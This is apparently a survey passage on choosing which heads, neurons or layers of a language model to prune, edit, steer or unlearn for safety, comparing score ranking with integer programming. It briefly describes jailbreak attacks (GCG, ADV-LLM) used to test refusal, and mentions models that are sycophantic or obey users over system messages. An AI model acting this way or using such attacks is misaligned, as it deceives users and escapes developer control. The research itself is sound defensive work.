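# Discrete solvers for choosing which parts of a language model a safety intervention changes

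## What it means to choose which parts of a model to change

Component selection is the task of deciding which parts of a trained language model a safety intervention will change. Developers intervene inside a model to make it refuse dangerous requests, reduce its bias or remove hazardous knowledge. They usually change only a small part of the network, because changing all of it can damage abilities they meant to preserve. Each part is either selected or not, so the task belongs to discrete optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices among separate alternatives. Researchers have begun to apply that field's mature software, here called discrete solvers, to neural networks, but most work on safety interventions still relies on simpler rules.

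### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model, describes each layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to the running list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream.

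A model's components are all made of weights, the individual numbers that training adjusts. The attention block contains several parallel heads. Each head computes how relevant the other available tokens are to the current one and copies information from them accordingly. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, and its units are called neurons. One set of weights determines how strongly a neuron activates, and a second set determines what it adds to the stream. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

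Heads and blocks add their outputs to a shared sum, so an engineer can delete one term and the rest of the computation still runs. But the later layers then receive different inputs, so the effect of deleting one head can depend on what else has changed.

A component, in what follows, is any part that can be changed separately: a weight, neuron, head, layer or expert. The numbers involved vary enormously. The smaller of the two base models in *Beyond Magnitude* (2026), a study of how to route tokens to experts, has 182 million weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose design the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives in full, has 1.6 trillion. It is not the largest model that outsiders can download and modify: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported in July. Multiplying out the figures for each layer gives these totals:

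| Component | Small model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 61 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 7,808 |
| Experts | none (96 in its mixture version) | 23,485 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 36,864 | about 72 million |
| Weights | 182 million | 1.6 trillion |

Authors use the word "neuron" differently, so their counts aren't always comparable. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which gives 4,608 neurons for DistilGPT2 and 76,800 for GPT2-xl. Counting the units inside the blocks, as the table does, would give four times as many for these models.

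Some researchers select other units. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) selects single entries of a block's output. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) selects edges, the connections between components, to find the circuit (the sub-network) that performs a given task. A finer unit allows a more precise change but requires a larger search.

### Four kinds of intervention

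Pruning removes the selected components, normally by setting their weights or outputs to zero. Engineers use it mainly to compress models, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points out that pruning for compression does not target any particular knowledge. Pruning for safety selects components because they contribute to an unwanted behaviour. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads whose removal lowers gender bias without raising perplexity much. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

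In editing, choosing a weight means overwriting it with a new value. The most familiar use of editing is to replace one stored fact with another, but it can also repair a malfunction. In *Tree-Ising*, Salloum and Ali (2026) edited a small reasoning model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. They changed 112,630 weights in two layers by flipping signs and multiplying by powers of two.

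Steering adds a vector to the activations (the numbers passing through the network) at selected layers or heads while the model runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. A common way to build the vector is to take the average activation on texts that show a behaviour and subtract the average on texts that show the opposite. Where to add the vector is a separate decision from how to build it, and *TopoSteer* (2026) bases its method for choosing layers on this distinction. *REAL* (2025) also separates the two decisions when steering heads. It first chooses a subset of heads, then computes their vectors.

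Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data, facts or capabilities from a model while preserving its other abilities. Under the strictest definition, the resulting model must have the same statistical distribution as one retrained from scratch without the data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unlearning from behavioural suppression, which blocks an answer but may leave the underlying influence recoverable. When developers restrict unlearning to part of the network, they select the components that further training may alter and freeze the rest.

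The four categories overlap because unlearning is a goal, while pruning, editing and steering are operations. A developer might prune neurons to unlearn something, for example. A result about selecting neurons for pruning does not necessarily apply to selecting neurons for retraining, even if the two selections look identical.

### The selection problem

All four can nevertheless share one mathematical form. Number the components from 1 to N and let x be a mask: a list of N zeros and ones in which xᵢ = 1 means that component i is in the selection. The problem is then to

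maximise S(x)

subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≤ k,

U(0) − U(x) ≤ δ,

and xᵢ = 0 or 1 for every i.

The safety effect S(x) is how much the target behaviour improves over the untouched model when the intervention acts on the components selected by the mask x. The budget k is the largest number of components the mask may select. The utility U(x) is the changed model's performance on ordinary tasks, and U(0) is the untouched model's performance, since its mask is all zeros. The tolerance δ is the largest loss of utility the developer will accept.

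Published methods use different parts of this formulation. Yan and colleagues maximise a metric under a budget and set no limit on lost utility, since their purpose is to find which components carry, for instance, a gender stereotype. They note that one can also look for the smallest selection that reaches a target. Dasu and colleagues combine both aims in a single cost, ε · bias + (1 − ε) · perplexity, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets their relative weight, and they set both a minimum and a maximum number of pruned heads. In a safety setting, a weighted sum has the drawback that a large enough drop in bias can offset any amount of damage to the model's general ability, which a fixed limit on lost utility would rule out. Salloum and Ali instead add a penalty for every changed weight and increase it until the edit fits the budget.

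The mask fully specifies a pruning intervention, but an edit also needs new values and a steering vector needs a strength. Zhang and colleagues write the general weight update as θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ, where θ is the old weights, θ′ is the new weights, Δθ is the change, and the mask M applies that change only at the selected positions (⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication). S(x) has no definite value until some rule supplies Δθ. Salloum and Ali fix one possible change for each candidate weight in advance, leaving only the choice of whether to apply it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) searches over pairs of one layer and one strength, rather than over subsets, and tests one pair per trial. For unlearning, the training that follows the selection determines the change.

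How difficult the problem is depends largely on interaction, the difference between the effect of changing two components together and the sum of their separate effects. If there were no interactions and no limit on utility, the best mask would contain the k components with the largest positive individual effects. Yan and colleagues measured interactions between pairs of attention heads in GPT2-small on a gender-bias dataset. Some pairs had a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and others had a smaller one. By contrast, when Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered two models of 8 billion weights towards personality traits, the interactions between layers were about a hundred times smaller than the individual effects. Where interactions are large, individual effects no longer identify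 the best mask, and trying every mask is infeasible because even GPT2-small's 144 heads allow more than 10⁴³ combinations.

### Metric, surrogate and solver

Claims about selection methods are easy to misread unless the reader distinguishes the true metric, the surrogate objective and the solver. Dasu and colleagues' work on bias shows all three clearly.

Measuring the true metric requires applying a mask and running the changed model. In this case, the pruned model continues prompts that mention different social groups, and a separate classifier scores the toxicity of each continuation. Bias is the sum of the distances between each group's average toxicity and the average across groups. Testing one mask this way takes several minutes on a model with billions of weights, which makes a long search impractical.

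A surrogate objective is a fast-to-compute formula or small model that replaces those runs. Dasu and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict bias and perplexity directly from the mask, with a mean squared error of at most 0.01. The solver is the procedure that searches over masks. They used simulated annealing, a random search that adds or drops one head at a time and sometimes accepts a worse selection, though less often as it proceeds. The search uses only the networks' predictions, so it doesn't run the language model.

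Other studies fill the same roles differently:

| Study | True metric | Surrogate objective | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasu and colleagues | Bias and perplexity after pruning | Small networks that predict both | Simulated annealing |
| Salloum and Ali | Accuracy on mathematics problems | Quadratic formula built from recorded activations | Simulated annealing or simulated bifurcation |
| Nikankin and colleagues | How faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour | Sum of scores for single edges | Greedy algorithm or integer programming |
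| Nelwan and Wicaksono | Probability of the answer that fits a trait | None, or the sum of single-layer effects | Exhaustive search, or taking the top layers |

A solver's optimal selection is guaranteed to be optimal only for the surrogate. Nikankin and colleagues found that integer programming reached clearly higher total scores than the greedy algorithm, but the circuits were not much more faithful. They suspected that the edge scores did not reflect true importance well. Salloum and Ali kept their surrogate and changed the solver from annealing to simulated bifurcation, a method borrowed from physics. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 54.6% with annealing and 55.1% with simulated bifurcation, a difference within statistical noise. Neither experiment tested a safety behaviour, since the first was about interpreting models and the second about repairing loops in reasoning.

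The true metric can itself be a narrow measure of what a developer cares about, and a better solver cannot correct for a metric that measures the wrong thing. Nelwan and Wicaksono, for example, scored yes-or-no answers to questions about traits, and they caution that these scores do not establish how the model behaves in general.

### Five approaches and where researchers have used them

The simplest approach, top-k selection, scores each component separately and takes the k highest. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), for example, identifies "refusal heads" by how closely each head's output aligns with a direction associated with refusing. Integer programming writes the surrogate and the limits as formulas whose variables must equal 0 or 1, and a solver may then be able to prove that no other selection does better under those formulas. Greedy selection repeatedly adds whichever component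 helps most given those already chosen, and it has a mathematical guarantee when the objective has a form of diminishing returns called submodularity. SAT solvers decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and formal verification uses them, among other tools, to prove statements about a network's behaviour over a range of inputs. Yan and colleagues use a soft mask, whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train networks) can find good values before the mask is made binary.

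Discrete solvers have mostly been used for pruning, usually to compress models, though Dasu and colleagues' study of bias is an example closer to safety. Salloum and Ali applied them directly to weight editing to repair reasoning loops, but that work was published only in November 2026. Methods that edit "safety neurons" have generally found those neurons in other ways. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) lists the usual ones as contrasts between activations, simple classifiers, and scores from deleting neurons.

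Most unlearning work has not used discrete solvers. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) formulates the choice of heads and feed-forward filters as a discrete mask problem, but then prioritizes the modules with the highest importance scores. In *CLUE*, however, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver to sort neurons into those to retrain for forgetting, those to leave alone and those on which these two demands conflict.

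These tools have been used even less for steering. According to *LocUS* (2026), developers commonly choose layers by trying them in turn, and the few methods that choose heads have set the number of heads by hand or by trial and error. *LocUS* found no earlier automatic procedure that would work for any property. Nelwan and Wicaksono did search subsets of layers exhaustively, but their 32-layer models have only 4,960 possible triples, few enough to test them all.

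## The case for ranking components one at a time

Most developers of safety interventions rank components by score and keep either the top k or all those that pass a threshold. The surrogate objective is then the sum of the selected components' scores, and the solver is a sort. Sorting always finds the largest possible sum, so a more powerful solver would return the same selection from the same scores. A bad selection must therefore come from the scores or from adding them up.

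### Three kinds of score

The most direct score is the ablation effect, which measures what changes when one component is missing. Let B(x) be the strength of an unwanted behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests the model answers, after the developer sets the components in mask x to zero. Let eᵢ be the mask that selects only component i. The ablation effect is

Aᵢ = B(0) − B(eᵢ).

When the intervention is pruning, Aᵢ equals S(eᵢ), the true safety effect of pruning component i alone. But every component needs its own evaluation, which is feasible for a thousand heads but not for millions of neurons.

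Gradient times activation replaces those evaluations with an estimate. Here B must be a smooth quantity, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. If aᵢ is the component's activation, the derivative ∂B/∂aᵢ gives the rate at which B changes with it. Setting the activation to zero therefore lowers B by approximately

Gᵢ = the average over prompts of aᵢ · ∂B/∂aᵢ.

One forward and one backward pass per prompt give the derivatives for all components. The estimate assumes that B changes linearly as an activation goes from its current value to zero, which is often false for a change this large. Some methods therefore average the derivative over several points between the two values.

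The difference in mean activation needs only forward passes:

Dᵢ = (average of aᵢ over prompts that show the behaviour) − (average of aᵢ over prompts that do not).

Dᵢ is a single number for a neuron but a vector for a head or a layer, so the developer needs a rule to turn the vector into a score, such as taking its length. Dᵢ also measures association, whereas the other two scores measure or estimate an effect. A neuron may respond strongly to harmful prompts and still contribute nothing to the refusal.

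### Strengthening the parts of a model that refuse

*From Detection to Refusal*, published in September 2026, is a complete example of ranking with safety as its goal. Chu, Sun and Weng began with 51 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the wording that made one of them harmful. In one pair, a request to make a bomb became a request to make a model. They then ranked components in three groups:

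1. They scored each attention head by how much more attention it paid to the changed word in the harmful version than in the harmless one. The highest-scoring heads are the "harmful detection heads".
2. At each layer they averaged the residual stream while the model refused the harmful prompt and subtracted the average while it answered the harmless one. This difference in means is the refusal direction. They scored each head by how far its output during refusals points along that direction, and the top scorers are the "refusal heads".
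3. They scored feed-forward neurons against the same direction to find "safety neurons".

The edit doubles the output weights of the top 3% of heads in each head group and multiplies those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, 3% is about 31 of 1,024 heads. The edit requires no training and doesn't slow the model down. For each model, the researchers used the combination of groups that had worked best.

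They tested six models with GCG, an attack that appends a string of tokens optimised to make the model comply. For the main test they generated new strings against each edited model, and a classifier judged whether the responses were safe. They also measured accuracy on four standard benchmarks and refusals of harmless requests that merely look harmful:

| Model | Safe responses under attack | Average accuracy lost (points) | Harmless requests refused |
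|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% → 98% | 1.5 | 38.8% → 45.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 53% → 87% | 2.8 | 69.4% → 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% → 62% | 2.0 | 31.6% → 48.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 10% → 18% | 0.2 | 19.7% → 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% → 70% | 4.1 | 18.8% → 28.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% → 89% | 1.6 | 26.1% → 35.9% |

On average, this simple procedure raised safe responses from 43% to about 70%, a large gain, and lowered accuracy by about two points. On Llama-3-8B, it produced 99% safe responses, nearly matching the 100% from a defence that requires adversarial training. The accuracy loss understates the side effects, because five of the six models also refused more harmless requests, with Mistral-7B refusing 17 points more. Attackers who adapt to the edit can also undo part of the gain. The edited Mistral-7B responded safely to 87% of attacks optimised against the original model, but to only 62%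 of those optimised against the edited version.

The ranking was fairly stable. When the researchers repeated it on random samples of 80% of the prompt pairs, the overlap between the resulting sets of refusal heads (shared heads as a fraction of all heads in either set) ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across models. Choosing the strength of the edit required more care, since multiplying the same Llama-3-8B heads by 4 instead of 2 reduced safe responses from 99% to 8%.

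*NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of components contributes, as opposed to the rest of the method. It scores each neuron by the gradient of the probability of a safe response. The gradient is averaged as the neuron's activation moves from its value on a harmful question alone to its value when the question comes with a jailbreak prompt, which is written to get round the model's safeguards. The method selects the top k neurons for safety and a second group that scores highest on ordinary questions, then trains scaling factors for both groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 49.7% of attacks with this method, up from 10.8%, but only 8.5% when the scoring step was removed. The paper does not specify how the version without scoring picked its neurons, so the result supports careful selection in general more than ranking in particular.

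Pan and colleagues also found that a larger k improves safety but lowers text quality. Raising the number of safety neurons from 500 to 2,000, with 500 utility neurons, increased refusals of attacks from 41% to 84%. But the entropy of the model's text, their measure of its richness, fell from 5.3 to 3.3 bits. Depending on the thresholds, between 64 and 104 neurons belonged to both the safety group and the utility group, an overlap that ranking by safety alone would not reveal.

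### Ranking for unlearning

One remedy is to put utility into the score. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, compared each neuron's importance on a forget set, which represents the ability to be removed, with its importance on a retain set, which represents what the model should keep:

score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε).

I is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method deletes the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons, recomputes the scores and repeats. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20% by the time accuracy on computer code had fallen by 80%. In GPT2-Large, pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons reduced toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. These experiments all ran on a single consumer graphics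 card.

The knapsack problem, which asks how to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items, helps justify dividing one importance by the other. If the neurons' contributions to forgetting added up, and so did the losses in utility from deleting them, then choosing neurons under a limit on lost utility would be a knapsack problem. Taking items in order of value per unit of weight, until one no longer fits, falls short of the best solution by less than the value of that item. With thousands of neurons, each making a tiny contribution, the shortfall would be negligible. However, the ranking depends on average activation, which is only a rough proxy for the effect of deleting a neuron.

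Pruning deletes the selected neurons, but a ranking can also decide which ones further training may change. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, build a mask of "critical neurons" this way. They scale each neuron's activation from zero to its original value in m equal steps and compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set at each step:

score(n) = (1/m) · Σ over steps and examples of β · ∂L/∂a,

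where β is the original activation, a is the scaled activation and L is the loss. A neuron is critical if its score exceeds a fixed fraction, 0.1 or 0.3 in the main experiments, of the highest score in its layer. Training then raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. It may change the attention layers and the critical neurons, while all other weights stay frozen.

The size of the mask varied widely. In Llama-2-7B it contained 722 of 131,072 neurons on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, and 1,870 on LUME, which mixes stories, invented personal data and real documents. In the smaller OLMo-1B it contained 29,554 of 32,768 neurons on TOFU and 23,089 on LUME, so the method localised little there.

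Agarwal and colleagues compared the mask with the same training applied to all the feed-forward neurons. With the mask, Llama-2-7B's score for retained knowledge on LUME rose from 0.62 to 0.71, and the model forgot slightly more of what it should. On TOFU, accuracy on the retain set rose from 72% to 78%, but the model also answered 20% of the forget-set questions correctly, up from 10%, and the overall score stayed at 0.796. They did not test a random mask of the same size, so the gain in utility may come partly from changing fewer neurons, whichever ones they are. In a further experiment, excluding neurons that also mattered for the retain set made the results slightly worse, which also suggests this.

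A brief literature search found no unlearning method that chooses components with an integer program, a knapsack formulation or submodular selection, though one may exist. The closest was *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which uses the curvature of the training loss to find weights in wide, flat regions and updates only those weights.

### Ranking for steering

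*LocUS* automatically chooses which attention heads to steer and how many. It starts with a list of words related to the property, such as insults for toxicity. Each word corresponds to a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word. *LocUS* scores each head by the share of its output that a small set of these directions can reproduce, and keeps every head that scores more than two standard deviations above the model's average. It then restricts each head's steering vector to the word directions. In the main experiments, on models of 7 to 8 billion weights, *LocUS* selected between 32 and 49 of roughly 1,000 heads. It selected as few as 19 when the researchers fitted it on a separate collection of toxic comments.

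Its developers compared it with steering every layer by the difference in means, and with two earlier ways of choosing heads. ITI trains a linear classifier on each head's output and picks the heads whose classifiers perform best. SMH picks one layer, then the heads within it whose outputs align best with the steering vector. The toxicity rates were as follows:

| Method | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B | Llama-8B |
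|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.237 | 0.241 | 0.132 |
| Every layer | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| ITI | 0.102 | 0.332 | 0.145 |
| SMH | 0.075 | 0.016 | 0.115 |
| *LocUS*, head selection only | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| *LocUS*, complete | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

Head selection accounts for most of the improvement over steering every layer. The comparison with ITI is more revealing because both methods rank heads and selected the same number of them, yet ITI made two of the models more toxic. According to *LocUS*, this happened because a classifier can detect toxicity in the outputs of many heads, but only a few heads write strongly in the toxic direction. The choice of score can therefore determine whether ranking works at all, and a better solver would not have made up for ITI's scores.

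Across toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *LocUS* worked better than steering every layer in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The exception was sycophancy on Llama-8B, where no method had much effect. The advantage held on a model with 67 billion weights, where the rule selected about 3% of 6,080 heads. But the steered models wrote less fluently. The developers accepted any steering strength that at most doubled perplexity on validation text, and *LocUS* usually raised perplexity more than the other methods did, so part of its advantage may come from stronger steering.

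The evidence on ranking layers is weaker. *TopoSteer* takes pairs of texts that differ in the target behaviour and computes the shift in activations within each pair. It treats the shifts at each layer as points and scores the layer by their spread, measured as the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting them all. It then adds steering vectors to the K highest-scoring layers. The tests covered five models, six personality traits and budgets of one to three layers. They mainly compared TopoSteer with LayerNavigator, which ranks layers by how well their activations separate the two kinds of text and how consistently the shifts point in one direction.

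*TopoSteer* reports ten wins, one tie and four losses in fifteen comparisons, counting the better of two versions of the score each time. The standard version alone won seven, tied one and lost seven. Random layers were sometimes almost as good. With three layers on Llama-8B, they gave the desired answer a probability of 85.8%, against 85.9% for the standard version. On Qwen-3B, by contrast, the alternative version reached 79.7% and LayerNavigator 66.2%. These tests measured personality traits, not refusal or any other safety behaviour.

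A method by Nelwan and Wicaksono tests candidate layers and then learns to choose among them for each prompt. *TopoSteer* reports that this method did better by 2.35 percentage points on average, but took about twice as long to run (15.9 minutes against 8.4 for all six traits). The difference is a rough estimate of how much performance a developer loses by never testing a layer before choosing it.

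In some cases, the choice of components hardly affects the target behaviour but helps avoid damage. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that obey a user's message when it conflicts with the developer's system message, which should take priority. In a single pass over the prompt, they calculate how much each message contributes to the model's first output token through each attention head. They then amplify the system message and weaken the user's message in the heads where the user's message contributes more.

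In four settings, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in 7% to 11% of conflicts without steering. Steering the selected heads raised this to between 79% and 86%. Steering every head added another 0.4 to 1.4 points, but it also raised the share of outputs that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. Zeng and colleagues also tried random heads, the heads their rule had rejected, and a gradient-based score. They report that their rule matched or beat all of these on accuracy and caused the fewest collapses. Since steering every head improved the main metric so little, a more elaborate search would have little left to gain on it.

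### Why ranking is hard to beat, and what it assumes

The first argument for ranking is that it takes little computation. Computing gradient scores for every neuron in a model takes only a few passes over some prompts, and sorting the scores takes almost no time. A search over subsets needs either many more runs of the model or a surrogate objective that someone has to build and check. Ranking is also easy to inspect, because a developer can see why each component was selected, and easy to adjust, because changing k, the number of components selected, doesn't require a new search. The results are often good enough that a discrete solver has little room to improve on them. It would have to beat Llama-3-8B's 98% safe responses, or a toxicity rate of 0.003, by enough to justify the extra work.

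In theory, ranking also gives a near-optimal selection when interactions between components are small in total. Suppose that, for every mask within the budget, the sum of the scores differs from the true safety effect by at most η. The true effect of the top-k selection is then at most 2η below the best possible, because its own sum may be up to η too high and the sum for the best mask up to η too low.

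Whether interactions between components are small depends on the components and the intervention. For steering layers, the evidence suggests they are. Nelwan and Wicaksono measured very weak interactions between layers. *TopoSteer* also tried choosing layers one at a time and recomputing the scores on the steered model after each choice. This should have helped if interactions mattered and the scores could capture them, but with the standard score it lowered the result in eight of ten comparisons, usually by less than half a point. For pruning, Pochinkov and Schoots found that recomputing the scores between rounds worked slightly better than deleting everything at once. One reason they give for recomputing is that other parts of a network can take over the work of a deleted part.

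The effects of changing different components on refusal don't always add up. *From Detection to Refusal* tests Llama-3-8B against ADV-LLM, an attack that trains a language model to write jailbreaks. The unedited model responded safely to 14% of these attacks. Scaling up the detection heads alone raised this to 37%, the refusal heads alone to 54%, and the safety neurons alone to 23%. If these gains added up, scaling both groups of heads would give 77%, and scaling all three groups would give 86%. Instead, scaling both groups of heads gave 89%, and scaling all three groups gave 27%. The two groups of heads reinforced each other, but adding the neurons, which helped on their own, removed most of the gain.

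These interactions show that components with good individual scores can make a bad selection. They don't show which individual components conflict, because they are between whole groups at fixed strengths. The researchers found the problem by testing the combinations, and they kept the best one for each model. Three groups have only seven combinations, but 1,024 heads have far too many to test, and individual scores contain no information about which heads conflict.

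## The case for integer programming when components interact

A surrogate objective needs pairwise terms to represent conflicts between components. The simplest is a quadratic function of the mask, and minimising it under a budget is an integer program. Researchers have developed this approach to compress and interpret networks, so their results bear on safety only indirectly.

### Deriving the quadratic surrogate

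Let w̄ be the trained weights, w the weights after the intervention and L the loss, the error that training reduces. Near w̄, a Taylor expansion gives

L(w) − L(w̄) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)(wⱼ − w̄ⱼ).

The gradient gᵢ is the slope of the loss as weight i changes. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which that slope changes as weight j changes. The expansion omits terms of third and higher order, which are negligible only while w stays close to w̄.

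Pruning sets the selected weights to zero, so wᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)w̄ᵢ, and the change in weight i is −xᵢw̄ᵢ. Substituting this into the expansion gives the cost of a mask:

C(x) = −Σᵢ w̄ᵢgᵢxᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ w̄ᵢHᵢⱼw̄ⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Many methods drop the first sum, which is justified if training has reached a minimum of L, where every slope is zero. But Benbaki, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast as CHITA* that developers often stop training early. The slopes are then not exactly zero. Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* that keeping the first sum improved their results with little extra computation.

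Dropping the first sum is not justified when L measures an unwanted behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, because training did not minimise that quantity. A safety intervention would therefore need one surrogate for the behaviour, with the first sum included, and another for utility. The limit on lost utility would become a quadratic constraint.

The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian supply the interactions. Because xᵢ is 0 or 1, xᵢ² equals xᵢ, so removing weight i alone costs

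cᵢ = −w̄ᵢgᵢ + ½w̄ᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

Removing weights i and j together changes the loss by cᵢ + cⱼ + w̄ᵢHᵢⱼw̄ⱼ. The last term, the interaction, is positive when removing both weights raises the loss by more than cᵢ + cⱼ, for example because either weight can compensate for the other's removal. It is negative when the effects of the two removals partly cancel. Ranking weights by cᵢ amounts to setting every off-diagonal entry of H to zero.

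The derivation also works for neurons and heads if each component's output is multiplied by a gate, 1 − xᵢ, and the derivatives are taken with respect to the gates instead of the weights. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, few enough to store easily. The surrogate still omits effects that appear only when three or more components change together.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer must remove two of three components. Each has the value 1, the gradient of the loss is zero, and the Hessian H has diagonal entries 2, 2 and 3, with H₁₂ = 1.5, H₁₃ = −1 and H₂₃ = 0. The estimated increase in loss is then ½xᵀHx, where xᵢ is 1 if component i is removed and 0 otherwise. The estimates for removing each component alone are 1, 1 and 1.5.

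| Pair removed | Sum of separate costs | Interaction | True cost under the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Ranking picks components 1 and 2, which is the worst pair. The best pair includes component 3, even though removing it alone raises the objective the most. The result of greedy selection depends on how it breaks the tie between components 1 and 2. If it starts with 1, it then adds 3 and finds the best pair, but if it starts with 2, it ends with an objective value of 2.5.

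With three components, anyone can check every pair. An integer-programming solver handles larger cases by branching. It splits the problem into the cases x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, then splits each case again. For each branch, it calculates a lower bound on the objective, typically by letting the undecided entries take any value between 0 and 1. It discards a branch whose bound is no better than the best mask found so far. When no branches remain, the solver has proved that its mask is optimal for the surrogate. But in the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of components.

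### From Optimal Brain Damage to the Combinatorial Brain Surgeon

Results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, since most concern small networks that classify images. But they do show where the quadratic surrogate helps and where it fails.

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used second derivatives to prune a 2,578-weight network that read handwritten digits. Its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, too many to compute at the time, so they kept only the diagonal. They gave each weight the score ½Hᵢᵢw̄ᵢ² and deleted the weights with the lowest scores. The sum of the deleted weights' scores predicted the rise in error well until about 30% of the weights were gone, after which it was too low. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to the neglected off-diagonal terms, which matter more as the number of deletions grows, and to higher-order terms, which matter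 more once the method starts deleting large weights.

Three years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, reported that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they had examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole matrix. When it deletes weight q, it also shifts all the other weights to compensate:

shift = −(w̄_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q,

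where e_q is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. After this shift, the loss has risen by w̄_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq), and the method deletes the weight for which this number is smallest. Hassibi and Stork tested it on a nine-weight network that computes XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from several different trained versions, only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a suitable weight every time. In one version the other methods deleted weights without which the network could not learn XOR again, even with retraining.

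Optimal Brain Surgeon uses interactions to adjust the surviving weights, but it still chooses deletions one at a time. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, wrote the joint choice as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables are whole numbers and others are not. To remove a fraction r of N weights, the program is to

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)Hᵢⱼ(wⱼ − w̄ⱼ)

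subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N = rN, rounded up,

wᵢ = 0 whenever xᵢ = 1,

and xᵢ = 0 or 1 for every i.

The program chooses both the mask x and new values for the weights that remain. Yu and colleagues split it into two problems. The selection problem keeps the remaining weights fixed, which gives the cost C(x) without its first sum. The update problem finds the best values of the remaining weights for a given mask, which requires only linear algebra. In the worked example, after components 1 and 3 are removed, raising component 2 from 1 to 1.75 lowers the cost from 1.5 to about 0.94. Solving the two problems separately may miss the best joint solution, because the selection ignores how well the remaining weights could compensate.

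Nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing which weights to delete. Standard solvers can replace each product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable and three linear inequalities, but the number of variables then grows with the square of N. Yu and colleagues concluded that exact solvers would not scale to networks of reasonable size, so they used a local search. It starts from a randomised version of deleting the smallest weights, then repeatedly swaps a deleted weight with a kept one if this lowers the surrogate enough. The resulting mask is a feasible solution to the integer program, but the search does not prove that it is optimal.

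Joint selection made the most difference when almost all the weights were removed. With half the weights removed from a small digit classifier, accuracy was about 93.9% whichever way the weights were chosen. With 98% removed, accuracy was 66.6% with joint selection and 32.3% when the smallest weights were deleted. The update then lowered the jointly selected network's accuracy to 55.5%, even though it improved the value of the surrogate.

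On MobileNet, a larger image classifier with about 4 million weights, the selection barely mattered:

| Selection | Update of remaining weights | Accuracy, 60% removed | Accuracy, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | No | 41.9% | 6.8% |
| Joint selection | No | 43.1% | 7.6% |
| Smallest weights | Yes | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| Joint selection | Yes | 66.4% | 55.1% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the update, and deleting the smallest weights worked just as well as solving the selection problem. Comparing only the first and last rows would have made joint selection appear to improve the results by 24 to 48 points.

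### Avoiding the Hessian

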